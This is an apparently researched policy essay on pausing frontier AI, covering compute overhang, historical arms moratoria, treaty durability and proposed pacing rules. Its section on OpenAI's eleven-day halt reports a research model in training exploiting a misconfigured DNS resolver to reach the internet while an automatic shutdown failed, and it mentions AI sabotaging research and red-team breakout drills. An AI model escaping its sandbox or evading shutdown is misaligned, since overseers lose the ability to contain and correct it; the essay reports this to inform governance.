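Plan A would deliberately create an unusually large overhang, because it holds back software while compute keeps growing. Davidson calculates from the scenario's figures that compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Using that estimate, Davidson finds that if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in a day.

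The 2040 figure is very uncertain, because a small difference in the effect of compute compounds over a 10,000-fold increase. Gan's square-root law would make the explosion 100 times faster. Larsen's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute makes it six times faster, with an 80% chance that the true number is between 3.5 and 8. The top of that range implies an explosion about 4,000 times faster. Some research takes a fixed amount of time, which would presumably prevent anything that extreme, but even a tenfold speed-up would shorten a year-long explosion to about five weeks.

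The AI Futures Project proposes ensuring that the compute doesn't survive if the deal collapses. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, the United States would put the compute it builds after the deal in Mongolia, and China would put its new compute in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres so close to its rival. If the deal broke down, each would destroy its own equipment as it left, to stop the other from seizing it. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working.

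Both countries would then go back to a smaller reserve, called cold storage. Davidson gives the shares as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, matching their positions before the deal. The reserve could include the weights of unusually safe models and large numbers of chips that can run only those models. If everything worked, the parties would lose nearly all the chip overhang but keep the algorithms they had published, so a new race would still be faster than the one they had avoided.

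Davidson doubts the plan would work. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and a fast intelligence explosion could be over by then. A country that planned to cheat could copy its models elsewhere, disable the shutdown mechanism on its chips and send troops to guard its data centres. The plan is also harder to run with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, for example, the United States might have to trust China to destroy some of Europe's compute.

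Above all, Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal and China responded by destroying American data centres, China would lose its own as well, while the United States might already have saved its best models. China's compute would also fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because each side is afraid to start the destruction, Plan A needs each side to be willing to start it. Because a cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly, the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests making the threat more believable by letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

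*Deal Decline*, a supplement to the Plan A scenario, puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years at about 50%, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. At a constant rate, that is about 0.07 a year, less than a quarter of the rate assumed for Pause B. A Plan A co-author considers this a bigger risk than a secret project, which has about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal or being on course to do so. These figures are personal judgments.

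The co-author also warns that a badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off than none, because it can use up political support and the leader's advantage and leave more chips for the race that follows. Even so, the same post gives a great future a 20% chance with no slowdown, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that relies only on harsh compute caps, and 95% with a well-run Plan A. The overhang matters much less to people who expect disaster anyway. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion already has a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster can't add much danger. But if the risk without a pause is 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, a collapsed pause could make one possible.

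## How earlier moratoria and arms limits held up

Estimates of how long an AI pause would last, and of the race that might follow it, rest mostly on models and personal judgment. Earlier halts to dangerous work by governments and scientists provide some evidence too. Five of these halts differ widely in their intended length, how closely anyone inspected them and what went wrong.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

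President Dwight Eisenhower announced on 22 August 1958 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain joined the halt, and the three governments began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped. According to Sonicbomb's *Operation Nougat*, a hobbyist's history of American tests, Eisenhower later extended the halt to the end of 1959. He then declared the United States free to test again but promised to give notice first, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the West did. From that point the moratorium had no end date, agreed text or inspectors.

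Eisenhower's one-year pause in nuclear testing lasted 34 months, even though the Geneva talks were going badly. Western negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspected underground explosions. Soviet leaders refused, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, because they feared the visits would expose how much they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes weapons establishments pushing hard for new tests. In the British archives, however, Moore found great reluctance to resume testing and no strong lobbying from the military or the atomic scientists (*The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*).

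Both superpowers prepared to resume nuclear testing before the moratorium ended. The US State Department's *August 1961* lists a White House request of 8 August for a standby plan for new tests. By then Nikita Khrushchev had decided to test again. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would restart, and dismissed Sakharov's objections. The Kremlin announced the decision on 31 August and fired the first test the next day. Because nobody had a right to inspect the preparations, other governments had one day's warning.

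The Soviet Union carried out 59 nuclear tests in 1961, all after announcing that it would resume testing, and 79 in 1962. One of the 1961 tests, at about 50 megatons, was the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States followed with 10 tests in 1961 and 96 in 1962, and Britain with two. The three countries carried out 246 tests in 16 months, compared with about 300 in the 13 years before the moratorium.

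If testing would otherwise have continued at the 1957 pace of 55 tests a year, the moratorium prevented about 156 tests, but this surge more than offset that reduction, adding about 173 tests above that pace over the next 16 months. At the 1958 pace of 116 a year, the moratorium prevented about 329 tests and the surge offset only 91 of them. However, 1958 was an unusual year because all three countries hurried to finish their tests before the deadline.

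Two years after the moratorium collapsed, the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. National Security Archive (2003) notes that they had first tried to ban all tests. They avoided the dispute over inspection by leaving out underground explosions, the only kind that was hard to detect from a distance. The Geneva talks during the moratorium helped prepare the treaty, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout probably did more to get it signed. The treaty is still in force, but it did not slow the arms race much, since countries carried out about 1,500 more tests, most of them underground.

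### The naval limits, 1922–1936

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a battleship race. According to a US Navy history, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan would have added more than 50 first-line ships and made the American fleet larger than the British one. Charles Evans Hughes, secretary of state under Wilson's successor, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that construction stop at once. In the treaty of February 1922 the three powers, with France and Italy, agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and fixed the size of each fleet, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain.

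The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice, without explanation. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended its halt on battleship building to the same date. Apart from two British ships that the treaty permitted, none of the three started a battleship for almost 15 years.

The treaty was only partly responsible for that delay. Congress would probably never have funded all of Wilson's ships, since it was unwilling to pay even for the fleet the treaty allowed. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build more of them until another treaty capped cruisers in 1930. An AI pause that stopped only large training runs would similarly push effort into better algorithms.

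The Washington Naval Treaty relied on each navy to report the dimensions of its own ships, without inspections, and by the 1930s Japan and Italy had built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit. But a change in Japanese politics brought the treaty down. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio it set between the fleets from the start. In 1931 the army seized Manchuria, in breach of a companion treaty on China. *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from the Japanese archive centre JACAR, recounts how the United States warned that it might in turn stop observing its promise not to build new fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. In 1933 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League of Nations, and on 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it was ending the naval treaty.

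The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* connects Japan's break with the naval limits to the defeat of the Japanese moderates who had sought security through cooperation. Rebel soldiers murdered one of them, the statesman Takahashi Korekiyo, in February 1936 after he had opposed the extremists' ambitions. Few people abroad were alarmed when Japan walked out of the last naval conference that winter. American and British leaders were sure they could win a race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement".

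Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington Naval Treaty expired. That November Japan began building the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the treaty's limit. Its designers had started work before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The United States laid down ten battleships between 1937 and 1941. The historian Stephen Pelz dates the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the failure of the Second London Naval Conference.

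### The pause in recombinant-DNA research, 1974–1976

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a new disease. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that looked most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. *Doomsday* describes only one known earlier attempt at such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

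The letter asked for a pause until scientists better understood the hazards, and proposed a conference to review them. The conference met at Asilomar in California seven months later. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should go on under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, had already set up an advisory committee in October 1974. The committee first met on 26 February 1975, immediately after Asilomar. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that required riskier experiments to use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

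Historians have found no clear breach of the moratorium. It was easy to keep, since few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and the pause delayed their work by only months. The rules that replaced it were soon broken. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and started again. After no accidents occurred, the NIH relaxed its rules step by step, beginning in 1979.

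Commercial investment in recombinant DNA began around the time the moratorium ended. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. In 1976 Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech to sell products made with it. A request for the same pause five years later would have involved companies accountable to investors.

### The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

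The United States gave up offensive biological weapons on its own initiative in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The British draft would also have banned research on them and provided for on-site inspection. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and has no end date. A party can leave with three months' notice, but none of the 189 parties has done so, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a survey of how eight treaties handle exit.

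While the treaty was taking effect, the Soviet Union was expanding its weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a large military testing site. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. US intelligence had fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons work, which might have led Soviet leaders to think that both sides were cheating. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that this had not affected the decision to expand the programme.

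Western governments had grounds to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention long before they had proof. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the weapons programme existed when President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted him. Moscow did not admit to the programme until January 1992, almost 17 years after the convention took effect, when Boris Yeltsin conceded "a lag in implementing" the convention (CISSM, 2019).

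Even a well-placed defector can reveal that a project exists without knowing what it is for. Managers at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had no access to the highest-level decisions, according to a National Defense University paper. The fullest history of the programme, a 900-page book, leaves its purpose and intended targets unexplained. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review by the Federation of American Scientists, also quotes the book's finding that the Soviet Union never completed a system for delivering germs by its SS-18 intercontinental missiles. So the cheating may have gained the Soviet Union little. A secret AI project would be more useful to its owner, who could use the result as soon as training ended.

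### The Iran nuclear deal of 2015

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators designed the limits around breakout time, here meaning the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), their instructions were to raise it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more.

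The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the country's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, by capping three quantities together. Iran could keep 300 kg of enriched uranium, enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent, and use 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type to do so. Arms Control Association (2021) puts the breakout time at two to three months before the talks and about 12 months under the deal, and US intelligence agencies also estimated about a year in 2019. The centrifuge limits would start to expire after ten years and the uranium caps after 15. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had broader access than in almost any other country, and some of their powers had no end date.

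The IAEA's reports for 2018 found Iran within the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. But President Trump withdrew the United States that May, 28 months after the limits took effect, objecting in part that they would expire. President Obama had never asked the Senate to approve the deal as a treaty, so Trump needed nobody's consent to leave.

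Iran kept to the limits for another year. According to CSIS's *The Art of Unraveling the Deal*, President Hassan Rouhani announced in May 2019 that Iran would stop observing the caps on its stockpiles, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to shield it from American sanctions. The US Institute of Peace lists the breaches that followed, beginning on 1 July 2019. By December 2020 the breakout time had fallen to three or four months. The deal had therefore kept Iran further from a bomb for almost five years, about half as long as the negotiators had intended. In 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

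Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The day before the 2025 attack, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA has never seen. The agency told its members last month that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Inspectors now know less about Iran's programme than they did when the deal was in force.

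### Length, inspection and political exit

| Case | Planned length | Actual length | Inspection | How it ended | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1 year, later open-ended | 2 years 10 months | None | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Groundwork for the 1963 partial ban |
| Naval limits | To the end of 1936 or later | Almost 15 years | None | Japan gave notice | A weaker treaty without Japan |
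| Recombinant-DNA pause | Until scientists had reviewed the risks | 7 months | None | Scientists agreed on guidelines | Federal safety rules |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it for almost 17 years | None | Has not ended | A ban with 189 parties |
| Iran nuclear deal | 10 to 15 years for the main limits | 28 months with the US, 3.5 years of Iranian compliance | Strict | The US withdrew | Little, and inspectors lost access |

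The planned lengths of these agreements were a poor guide to how long they lasted. The test moratorium lasted nearly three times as long as Eisenhower first proposed, and the Iran deal lasted a fraction of its term. The two commitments planned to run longest, on warships and germ weapons, did last longest, which fits the earlier calculation that a long pause likely to collapse usually gives more delay than a short one likely to hold. But the Soviet Union ignored the germ-weapons ban, so the ban's 51 years in force are weak evidence of how much weapons work it prevented.

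Inspection helps catch cheating but does little to stop a country from openly leaving an agreement. IAEA inspectors found no large breach of the Iran deal while the United States was in it, but the United States left anyway. The Soviet germ programme, which had no inspectors, ran for years in dozens of buildings. The test moratorium depended less on inspectors because each side could detect the other's large explosions from a distance. Neither could detect preparations for a test, though, and preparation is the part of a breakout that a rival most needs to see.

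Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all left openly, for reasons that better inspection would not have removed. Japan's militarists had taken over, Khrushchev was in a crisis over Berlin, and Trump had campaigned against the deal. Only the biologists' pause on DNA experiments, the shortest and narrowest, ended the way its organizers wanted. That is weak evidence that short, narrow pauses succeed, because they also ask for less, and this one might have gone worse if the review had found that the experiments were dangerous.

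### Counting how long agreements last

These five cases can't establish a breakdown rate for an AI pause. If the Biological Weapons Convention counts as unbroken, the five arrangements were in force for about 72 years in total and broke down three times, or about 0.04 breakdowns a year. If it counts as broken from the first day, there were four breakdowns in about 21 years, or 0.19 a year. The first figure is slightly below the rate of the hypothetical Pause A, and the second is nearly two-thirds of Pause B's 0.3. The estimate therefore changes almost fivefold depending on how one treaty is classified. The cases are also not a fair sample, because they are famous for the dramatic events that happened in them.

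Budlong's (2021) master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, examined 29 arms agreements that took effect after 1945 and counted an agreement as long-lived if it had lasted more than 24 years. Seventeen of the 29 had no verification. Agreements without verification tended to be long-lived, as did those with a nuclear-armed member and those with a body to settle disputes.

The finding about verification is weak evidence against using inspectors. Some of the unverified agreements are voluntary groups that coordinate export controls, and their members have little reason to leave because membership requires little of them. Governments also demand verification mainly when a rival has a strong motive to cheat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. The method also has flaws. Any agreement that took effect after 1996 was too young to count as long in 2021, and an agreement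 replaced by a later one counts as still in force. Budlong suggests that future studies use a hazard model, which would estimate a breakdown rate directly and handle young agreements properly.

Budlong measured how long agreements lasted, whether or not the parties obeyed them. The political scientist Andrew Reddie studied compliance in *Governing Insecurity*, a dissertation with its own data set. According to Budlong, Reddie found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the strictest kind, which lets one party demand an inspection at short notice. The second result may only mean that governments insist on such inspections when they already distrust the other side.

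Uppsala University (2026), summarising data on 80 years of arms agreements, found that nearly 40% have no oversight at all and that verified compliance has been declining for 30 years. Compliance can weaken before a treaty formally ends. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, but Atlantic Council (2026) calls it a "hollow shell" from the time Russia suspended its participation three years earlier. Treaties with no end date can also collapse. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a ban of unlimited duration on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

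The largest study, Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, applied survival curves to 7,966 international agreements of every kind that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Agreements that the Senate approved as treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Koremenos (2019) points out that Nyarko measures durability by how many years an agreement stays on the government's official list. An agreement can leave that list because it has served its purpose.

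Still, the result fits the Iran deal, and it is a reason to seek Senate approval for an AI pause. Approval does not make exit difficult, though. The Senate had approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002 after giving six months' notice. At least one government had used the exit clause in four of the eight treaties Finke surveyed: the 1972 treaty, the naval treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement.

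### Where AI differs

The naval powers could count battleships in harbour, and no navy could build another quickly. A trained AI model is a file. Anyone who steals it, or secretly keeps it when an agreement requires deleting it, can run as many copies as they have chips for. Governments can bomb a centrifuge hall, as they did in Iran, but they can't be sure of destroying every copy of a file. Chips are more like centrifuges, which is why most schemes for an AI pause count them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models its chip controls on nuclear safeguards and chemical-weapons inspections, while noting that no existing regime governs chips as it proposes.

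Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI than warships in another respect, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the two verification problems and warns that limits on military AI may add little security without credible checks. Inspectors would have to see what a data centre is doing as well as where it is, and companies would resist that to protect their trade secrets.

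Governments ordered every battleship and nuclear test, so a government that wanted to stop could do so. Private companies build frontier AI, and their investors expect returns. The nearest precedent for promises from these companies is the set of voluntary AI commitments they made to the White House, and an assessment cited in an article by Uppsala University found average compliance of just 53%. Private ownership has one advantage, because a government can fine a company, search its offices or jail its executives. It can do none of this to a rival state, and the Soviet Union's own police were no threat to its germ laboratories.

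AI also moves faster. A battleship took three or four years to build, so two years' notice from Japan gave its rivals time to respond. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Even four months may be too long, since data centres that serve customers during a pause could switch to training at once. After the Soviet announcement in 1961, Kennedy waited two weeks to resume underground tests and almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests, and the delay did the United States no lasting harm. A government that took eight months to answer an AI breakout could find that its rival had already overtaken it.

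## Short pauses as a way to build verification and enforcement

Some people who want a long halt to frontier AI would start with a short pause that governments could accept and that would create lasting institutions, as the biologists' pause on recombinant DNA did. It would give time to train auditors, register chips, agree on how to measure capability and get companies used to complying. The next pause could be longer, and it should be less likely to break down because all of that would already be in place.

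A register of chips makes a secret project harder to hide, because inspectors know what each data centre ought to contain. Auditors who have spent a year inside a company know what its ordinary work looks like. An agreed measure of capability makes it harder for a government to walk out over a disputed claim that its rival has pulled ahead. A company that has already reorganised its research around a rule also loses less by keeping it. None of this helps much against a president who simply dislikes the agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though the deal had excellent inspectors.

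### What a renewal is worth

Pause A, the hypothetical one-year pause, has a 95% chance of reaching its planned end and delivers about a year of delay. Suppose governments then renew it for nine more years with probability q, and that the work done in the first year brings the breakdown rate for those nine years down to 0.1, a third of Pause B's. The renewed pause would last 5.9 years on average, so

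total expected delay = 0.98 + 0.95 × 5.9 × q

Pause B, with ten years agreed at the outset and a rate of 0.3, delivers 3.2 years. The renewable version of A delivers more than that once q exceeds about 0.39, and at q = 0.5 it delivers 3.8 years. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the first year achieves something.

| Breakdown rate after renewal | Average time in force after renewal | Chance of renewal needed to match Pause B | Total delay if renewal is a coin toss |
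|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.2 years | 32% | 4.4 years |
| 0.1 | 5.9 years | 39% | 3.8 years |
| 0.2 | 4.2 years | 55% | 3.0 years |
| 0.3 | 3.1 years | 74% | 2.5 years |

The last row assumes that nobody learns anything in the first year, so the renewed pause is as fragile as B. In that case, starting with a short pause would make sense only if governments were fairly sure they would renew it. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If half of B's risk came from changes of government, which auditors can't prevent, even perfect verification would only lower the rate to 0.15, and the chance of renewal would have to be at least 47%.

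A small chance of renewal still matters if the short pause is easier to get. With no prospect of renewal, the short pause (A) has to be about 3.25 times as likely to be adopted as B. A 10% chance of renewal lowers that to 2.1 times, and a 25% chance to 1.3.

However, the parties to a ten-year pause could also train auditors and register chips in its first year. If B's rate also fell from 0.3 to 0.1 after a year, B would last 5.3 years on average, and A would need a 76% chance of renewal to match it. So short pauses are not inherently better for building institutions. The argument for starting with one has to be that a long pause isn't available yet, or that a long commitment would scare the parties off before the institutions existed.

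### Four rules in order of difficulty

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The following week, Lifland and colleagues published four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies, and suggested adopting them roughly in order from easiest to most demanding.

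Lifland and colleagues would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Inspectors would then only have to check whether any training was happening, which is easier than judging how much is too much. They treat the pause as a stopgap until rules exist that would let training resume, and would consider skipping it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

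The next rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company does in the open. That leaves 5% for everything else. By Greenblatt's formula, if a company now puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, its software progress would fall to about a third of its normal speed, even if it used the whole 5% for capabilities.

Under this design, auditors don't have to argue about whether a given experiment counts as safety work, an argument they would often lose. Instead, they check that the company publishes the code and outputs from that 25%, with limited exceptions. A company gains little from doing capabilities research that its competitors can read, and outsiders would notice a flagrant violation. Meanwhile, the government would learn to measure frontier capability and use the results to adjust the shares. It would measure capability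 with a single index that includes some private tests, so that companies can't train for them.

An alternative to compute shares is a rule that companies could use an AI in their own research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This lag would slow research and delay the point at which an AI is capable enough to sabotage that research or to shape its successor to its own ends. Lifland and colleagues would adopt either the shares or the lag, but not both.

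Lifland and colleagues would ideally cap risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would enforce a limit, such as a 1% existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) per month. A company could then go faster by showing that it was safe, and might accept algorithms ten times less efficient if they lowered its estimated risk. But a company that stayed just under 1% a month would run a risk of about 11% over a year, so a limit like that makes sense only for a short time. Risk estimates are also subjective, and Lifland and colleagues concede that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse this rule more easily than the others.

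Each rule is harder to enforce than the pause. Checking for training is simple, checking proportions takes auditors with deep access, and judging risk takes a profession that barely exists. A government that had worked through the earlier rules would have people who could attempt the last one. But Lifland and colleagues also say that the government could require pacing today with essentially no further preparation, so they don't need the pause to train enforcers. The pause keeps capability where it is while somebody writes the next rule.

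They would also like the domestic rules to grow into an international agreement as early as possible. That reverses the order in Plan A, their own scenario, in which the United States and China reach a deal before any serious domestic regulation.

### From a domestic halt to a moratorium

Fifteen months earlier, MIRI had set out a sequence that ends in the opposite place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who warned in 2023 about an indefinite pause.) The off switch might have several levels, and the simplest could cover only the United States.

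If an AI had already escaped or caused a disaster, the halt would begin with an emergency response. A short pause of months to years would follow to prepare a long moratorium, because the systems for verifying and enforcing one won't be ready on the first day. Barnett and Scher think the United States could begin alone if its lead were large enough, and negotiate while the lead lasted. Because a domestic halt would be expensive, it would also show other governments that the United States was sincere about the danger. If the lead were small, China would have to be part of the pause from the start.

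Scher and colleagues later estimated that a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which suggests that a domestic halt would leave little time for diplomacy. The naval powers agreed on a treaty within three months of Hughes's opening speech in 1921, but the test-ban talks that began in 1958 took nearly five years.

The moratorium itself would last as long as necessary, and Barnett and Scher mention years, decades or even centuries. People could still use narrow AI systems, such as in medicine, and the list of permitted activities would grow as researchers understood AI better. MIRI's short pause would therefore lead to a much longer halt, whereas Lifland and colleagues propose rules that become more selective over time so that development can continue.

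Barnett and Scher warn that a first pause could make a later one harder to achieve. Chips or critical knowledge might spread during the pause, bad rules might become norms, or the public might come to dislike the idea of pausing. Letting companies continue to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement would be an obvious way for chips to spread. Barnett and Scher also ask how a halt could survive a change of government, and note that it would have to be more durable than the Iran deal. They list this among about 400 research questions and don't answer it.

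### Waits that lengthen

A rule can also start with a short wait and lengthen it later. Wang suggests that the wait before a company may use a new model internally should start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90, because stronger models may have faults that take longer to find. These could include faults that appear only when many copies work together, or when one copy works on a long task and remembers what it did before.

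The auditor's first job in this scheme is simple, mostly receiving the models' digital fingerprints and recording dates. Harder duties come later, such as deciding when a model is substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait, which brings a whole model family under the rule, and penalising companies that wrongly said they weren't covered. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. An agency that had handled a few dozen 10-day waits would have practice in all this before the waits became long enough for companies to contest them.

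The drawback is that a short wait does little while it stays short. In the earlier toy calculation, a constant 10-day wait delays a 16-fold gain by about four weeks, and a constant 90-day wait delays it by about seven months. A wait that started at 10 days and jumped to 90 once capability had quadrupled would delay it by a little under four months, about half as much as the constant 90-day wait. If an agency lengthened the wait later than that, the delay would be shorter still.

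### OpenAI's eleven days

The nearest thing to an experiment with a short pause involved only OpenAI, which announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, according to Axios. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to the company's staff about pausing together with rival laboratories, and that the rivals might be hard to persuade.

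Nine days after Siddiqui's report, an OpenAI research model in training found a badly configured DNS resolver, a server that translates website names into addresses, and used it to get limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and started again on 1 October.

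In November, OpenAI described several safeguards that are now in place, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised its account in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). Frontier training runs have no live internet connection. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of their closed environments so that engineers can find the holes first. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system that tracks models' work across the company's research and cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output is also cut off if the stop system itself breaks.

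On 28 September, in the middle of the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in the nuclear and aviation industries, remains an "aspirational north star". The same day, OpenAI postponed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

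That is good progress for 11 days, but some of it would have happened anyway. OpenAI had started rebuilding its research systems after the Hugging Face incident in July, and had cut its training clusters off from the internet while training continued. The rebuild missed the resolver, though. OpenAI also admits it can't guarantee that the new barriers will stop a more capable model.

OpenAI's halt produced no outside auditors and no register of chips. OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart, which OpenAI announced on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. OpenAI had no obligation to notify anyone, but laboratories that had agreed to halt together would want to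 know the day one of them resumed.

The stop system may be the most useful thing for a future regulator. Checking a compute share or a nine-month lag requires a record of which models are running and for whom, and OpenAI now has much of that record in one place. An auditor would still have to check that it was complete.

If Altman and Brockman are right, the halt also hurt OpenAI's competitive position. A company that has lost ground this way is likely to want its rivals bound by the same rule next time, and OpenAI's November call for shared limits fits that.

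### Whether the tools need a pause

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools to pace AI development, and Barnett and Scher want the capacity to halt it built before it is needed. Governments could set up auditors and registers without a pause, which raises the question of whether a short first pause is needed to build them. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic while it trains new models. A pause also doesn't create verification by itself, as the nuclear test moratorium showed when it failed to settle the dispute over inspections.

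Governments should start on registers and capability measures now, because neither requires idle data centres. Some kinds of practice, however, do require a pause. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown before 20 September and learned that it didn't work only when it needed it. Arguably a drill would also have revealed the fault, and regulators could order drills without a pause. But a drill wouldn't show how long a disputed finding takes to resolve or whether companies restart in an orderly way. Companies also have little reason to give auditors deep access when no rule depends on what the auditors find.

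A short pause also lets inspectors learn from early mistakes. In Gan's main example, a follower can't overtake the leader within 12 months even without inspections, so those mistakes would do less harm than the same mistakes in year three. If governments renewed the pause, that margin would be gone, and the inspectors would have to be competent by then.

### Political will and the habit of expiry

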